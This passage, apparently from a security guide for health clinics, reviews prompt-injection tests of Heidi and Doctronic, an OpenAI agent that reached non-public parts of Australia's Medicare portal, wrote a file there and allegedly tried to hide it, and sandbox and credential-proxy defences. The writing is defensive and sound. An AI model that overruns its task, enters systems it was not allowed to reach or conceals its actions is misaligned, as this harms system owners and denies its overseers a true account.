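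Health New Zealand said the episode showed that its safeguards worked, because the test session was isolated and had no connection to its systems. The isolation did limit the damage, but the rule against diagnosing existed only as text in the model's input, and it failed. The rule also matters legally, because Australia generally exempts scribes from medical-device regulation on the grounds that they do not support diagnosis. Green cites Australian media reports that the country's regulator was reviewing the product.

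Code outside the model could enforce the rule more reliably. The application could accept only fixed requests, such as "write the note" or "write a referral letter", and flag any diagnosis in the draft that does not appear in the transcript or the clinician's own notes. Clinicians could not make other requests, and the check would sometimes flag a diagnosis only because the clinician had worded it differently.

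An indirect version of the attack, made through a patient's speech, would be more worrying. Mindgard's published extract of Heidi's instructions shows that the consultation transcript, including the patient's words, goes into the same prompt as the developer's rules. Mindgard reports only the effects of typed requests, so it is unknown whether speech could have had the same effect.

Mindgard has reported a similar weakness in a second health product, Doctronic's prescription assistant. SC Media's *Healthcare AI vulnerable to prompt injection, security experts warn* describes how Mindgard's researchers, again in a demonstration, got the assistant to reveal its instructions and accept changes to them. Mindgard's tests of two products show that such weaknesses reach the market, but not how common they are.

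When Mindgard first wrote to Heidi to disclose its findings, the company answered that it did not engage with unsolicited vulnerability reports. Its security team asked for the details later that day, after Mindgard said it would otherwise publish. Heidi Health's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2026) is marked version 1.0 and dated March, the month Mindgard published. Before buying a product, a clinic can check whether the supplier has such a policy.

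### OpenAI's agent in the Medicare statistics portal

Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service is a public website that offers downloadable totals for the country's health programmes, such as the number of claims for a procedure by age group. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent reached non-public parts of it.

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal evaluation. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

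OpenAI and the Australian government agree on much of what happened but describe it differently. OpenAI's account comes from its email to Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare portal, and from a later press statement. The government's account comes from remarks Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made to reporters on 24 September. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) and *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (Novaknown, 2026) report his remarks.

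| Question | What OpenAI says | What the government says |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent reach? | Aggregate health statistics, file names, and parts of internal program files and settings | Public and non-public files |
| Did it change anything? | It created one small test file and read it back | It wrote files to an internal server |
| Did it reach patient records? | No evidence of this | No evidence that it reached personal information, with investigations continuing |
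| What was it? | Actions that OpenAI "did not intend" | A hack |

Novaknown treated the claim about written files as uncorroborated because OpenAI's press statement mentioned only statistics and file names. OpenAI's email, which became public later, shows that the company had told Services Australia about a test file two weeks before Albanese spoke. How much the agent wrote is still disputed. Bettelheim also cites the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, for the more serious allegation that the agent appeared to try to hide what it had done. The passages of OpenAI's email that Information Age quotes do not mention this.

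The main reason no patient records leaked is probably that the portal was meant to publish totals. Keeping individual records on a different system limited the damage, even though the agency did not know the agent was there.

OpenAI took about twelve weeks to warn Services Australia. It had documented the incident internally by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs, but did not email the agency until 10 September. It wrote to a mailbox meant for tip-offs from the public, where staff found the message the following afternoon. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response.

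### Other people's agents as attackers

The clinic assistant's threat table lists people who might plant text for the model to read. The Medicare and Otter cases add a different attacker, an agent that somebody else runs for an ordinary purpose. Nobody needs to wish the clinic harm. A researcher might ask an agent for waiting times at local clinics, or a patient might ask one to find an earlier appointment. If the clinic's website refuses a request, the agent may keep trying other ways to complete its task.

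An agent may attack a clinic's appointment page if the page seems to help with its task, so a clinic that considers only criminals may wrongly decide that the page isn't worth attacking. An agent may also have genuine access, as Otter did when it used an invitation that the hospital had issued. An agent using a patient's login can see whatever the patient can.

The clinic can't control how other people's agents behave, so it has to limit what any request can reach. Public pages should run under an account that cannot read patient records or change files on the server. Every request for patient data should require a current login that gives access to that patient only. The system should alert a named person when one visitor makes an unusual number of refused requests. These standard website precautions work the same way whether a person or a program sends the request.

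The clinic also can't count on the agent's operator to warn it. Coker quotes Ax Sharma of Manifold Security as arguing that if OpenAI can't see its own agent entering another organisation's system in real time, other organisations should assume they can't either without dedicated monitoring. Manifold is a security company and may have a commercial interest in saying so, but the dates support the point. The clinic should publish an address for security reports and have somebody check it every day.

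The clinic assistant could also be the agent that enters somebody else's system. It has little opportunity to do so with a few narrow tools and a network allowlist. But if the clinic gave it open web access to look up a specialist's waiting times, it could do to a hospital what OpenAI's agent did to Services Australia.

### Nine agents at a health technology company

A security team can find problems before anyone exploits them. Maiti describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company, which audited them on 11 March 2026 and found four high-severity problems on three of the nine machines. The first was a settings file with 12 access keys, including keys to the company's code and its model supplier. The second and third were on two machines where any program could read the file containing all of the agent's credentials. The fourth was another model supplier key, left in a settings file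 on the third machine.

The company fixed all four the same day, but several medium-severity findings stayed open. Maiti does not report that anyone had used the keys. None of these problems came from how language models work, and an ordinary script can find a key in a settings file. The problems matter more on an agent's machine, though, because an attacker could use an injection to instruct the agent to read the file and send back the keys.

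Maiti sorts the risks into six domains and proposes four layers of defence.

| Domain | What could go wrong | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Keys sit in files that other programs can read | Credential proxy |
| Commands | An injected command installs software or changes another agent's settings | Sandbox |
| Outgoing traffic | The agent sends query results to an attacker's server | Network limits |
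| Prompts | An outsider's text passes for the owner's instruction | Prompt rules |
| Databases | A manipulated agent returns other patients' records | No layer of its own |
| Differences between machines | A fix reaches one machine but not another | Automated audit, outside the four layers |

A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what a program can do to the rest of the computer. Programs normally ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files or start other programs. Maiti's design uses Google's gVisor, a sandbox that places a substitute kernel in between to intercept each request and allow or block it. If planted text gets the agent to run a destructive command, the damage stays inside the sandbox. According to Maiti, gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, which is negligible beside the half-second to three seconds a model takes to answer.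 Reading files takes roughly 20% to 40% longer.

The credential proxy is a separate program that holds the agent's keys. Before it adds a key to a request, it checks the request's destination and size, and how many requests the agent has made. An attacker who takes over the agent can still send requests through the proxy, but can't copy the key and use it elsewhere.

Neither control limits which patients' records the agent may see. If the proxy accepts a query for all 40,000 charts, the attacker can run it without holding the key. Maiti names the missing controls, including database rules that filter rows and columns, but the four layers do not include them. The clinic assistant's orchestrator already keeps the access token away from the model, as a credential proxy would, and also ties each request to one patient. The assistant has less need for a sandbox because it can't run commands, but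 the software that opens scanned letters would be safer in one.

The fourth layer is a set of instructions about which text the model should trust. Maiti calls it the most brittle of the four, because it works only if the model follows the instructions. In this software, the agents could edit their own operating instructions, so one successful injection could have a lasting effect. A clinic should store the files containing those operating instructions where the agent can read but not change them.

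The paper's abstract describes the architecture as deployed, but its account of the work shows that only part of it was in place by 9 March. The machines had a firewall, connection logs, some filtering of web addresses and the written prompt rules. The gVisor sandbox, the credential proxy and the full network limits belonged to a design that Maiti calls the "current migration target". Maiti reports a 90-day deployment, but the dated steps cover only about five weeks. The paper gives no attack success rates from before or after the changes, so it does not show how well the design works.

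The company used another AI agent for the audit and gave it remote access to all nine machines. Maiti acknowledges that this access made the agent the most valuable target in the fleet, and suggests non-agent scanners as an alternative. An ordinary scanner is a better choice for a clinic that wants to find exposed keys and badly set file permissions, because text planted in a file cannot give it new instructions.

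### How much of this was prompt injection?

Of these four cases, only Heidi involved prompt injection, and it exposed no patient data. The Otter breach was the only one to expose identifiable patients, and it happened because old access had not been removed. In the Medicare case, an agent exceeded its task, and the nine-agent audit found misconfigured files. Researchers also found prompt injection flaws in two other products, Doctronic (in a test by Mindgard) and Copilot (the EchoLeak flaw).

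Limits on access would have helped with the leftover invitation, the agent in the statistics portal and the exposed keys, while injection detectors would not have. A clinic with little time should therefore start by closing old accounts, moving keys out of readable files and finding out which tools its staff use. Access limits also contain the model's errors and overstepping, which fits the wider case for distrusting it.

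These four cases can't show how often injection happens, because they are just ones that happened to become public, and some kinds of failure are much easier to notice than others. The Otter breach was obvious because the tool emailed 65 people. OpenAI found the Medicare incident only by searching back through its records. If a planted line altered a summary, the change would probably be taken for an ordinary mistake and not reported as an attack.

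Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, asks whether anyone will care about prompt injection while no case of real economic harm has made headlines. Willison was commenting on an essay by Johann Rehberger, which uses the sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea that organisations come to treat ignoring a safety rule as normal if they get away with it. That idea has helped to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. It also explains why a year without known incidents is poor evidence that a clinic is safe, but it doesn't show that undetected thefts have occurred.

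Once staff know a letter was forged, they can at least use the orchestrator's log of which documents the model received to find every draft the letter might have influenced. They can then check those drafts against the original records. Without the log, they would have to reread every draft written since the letter arrived.
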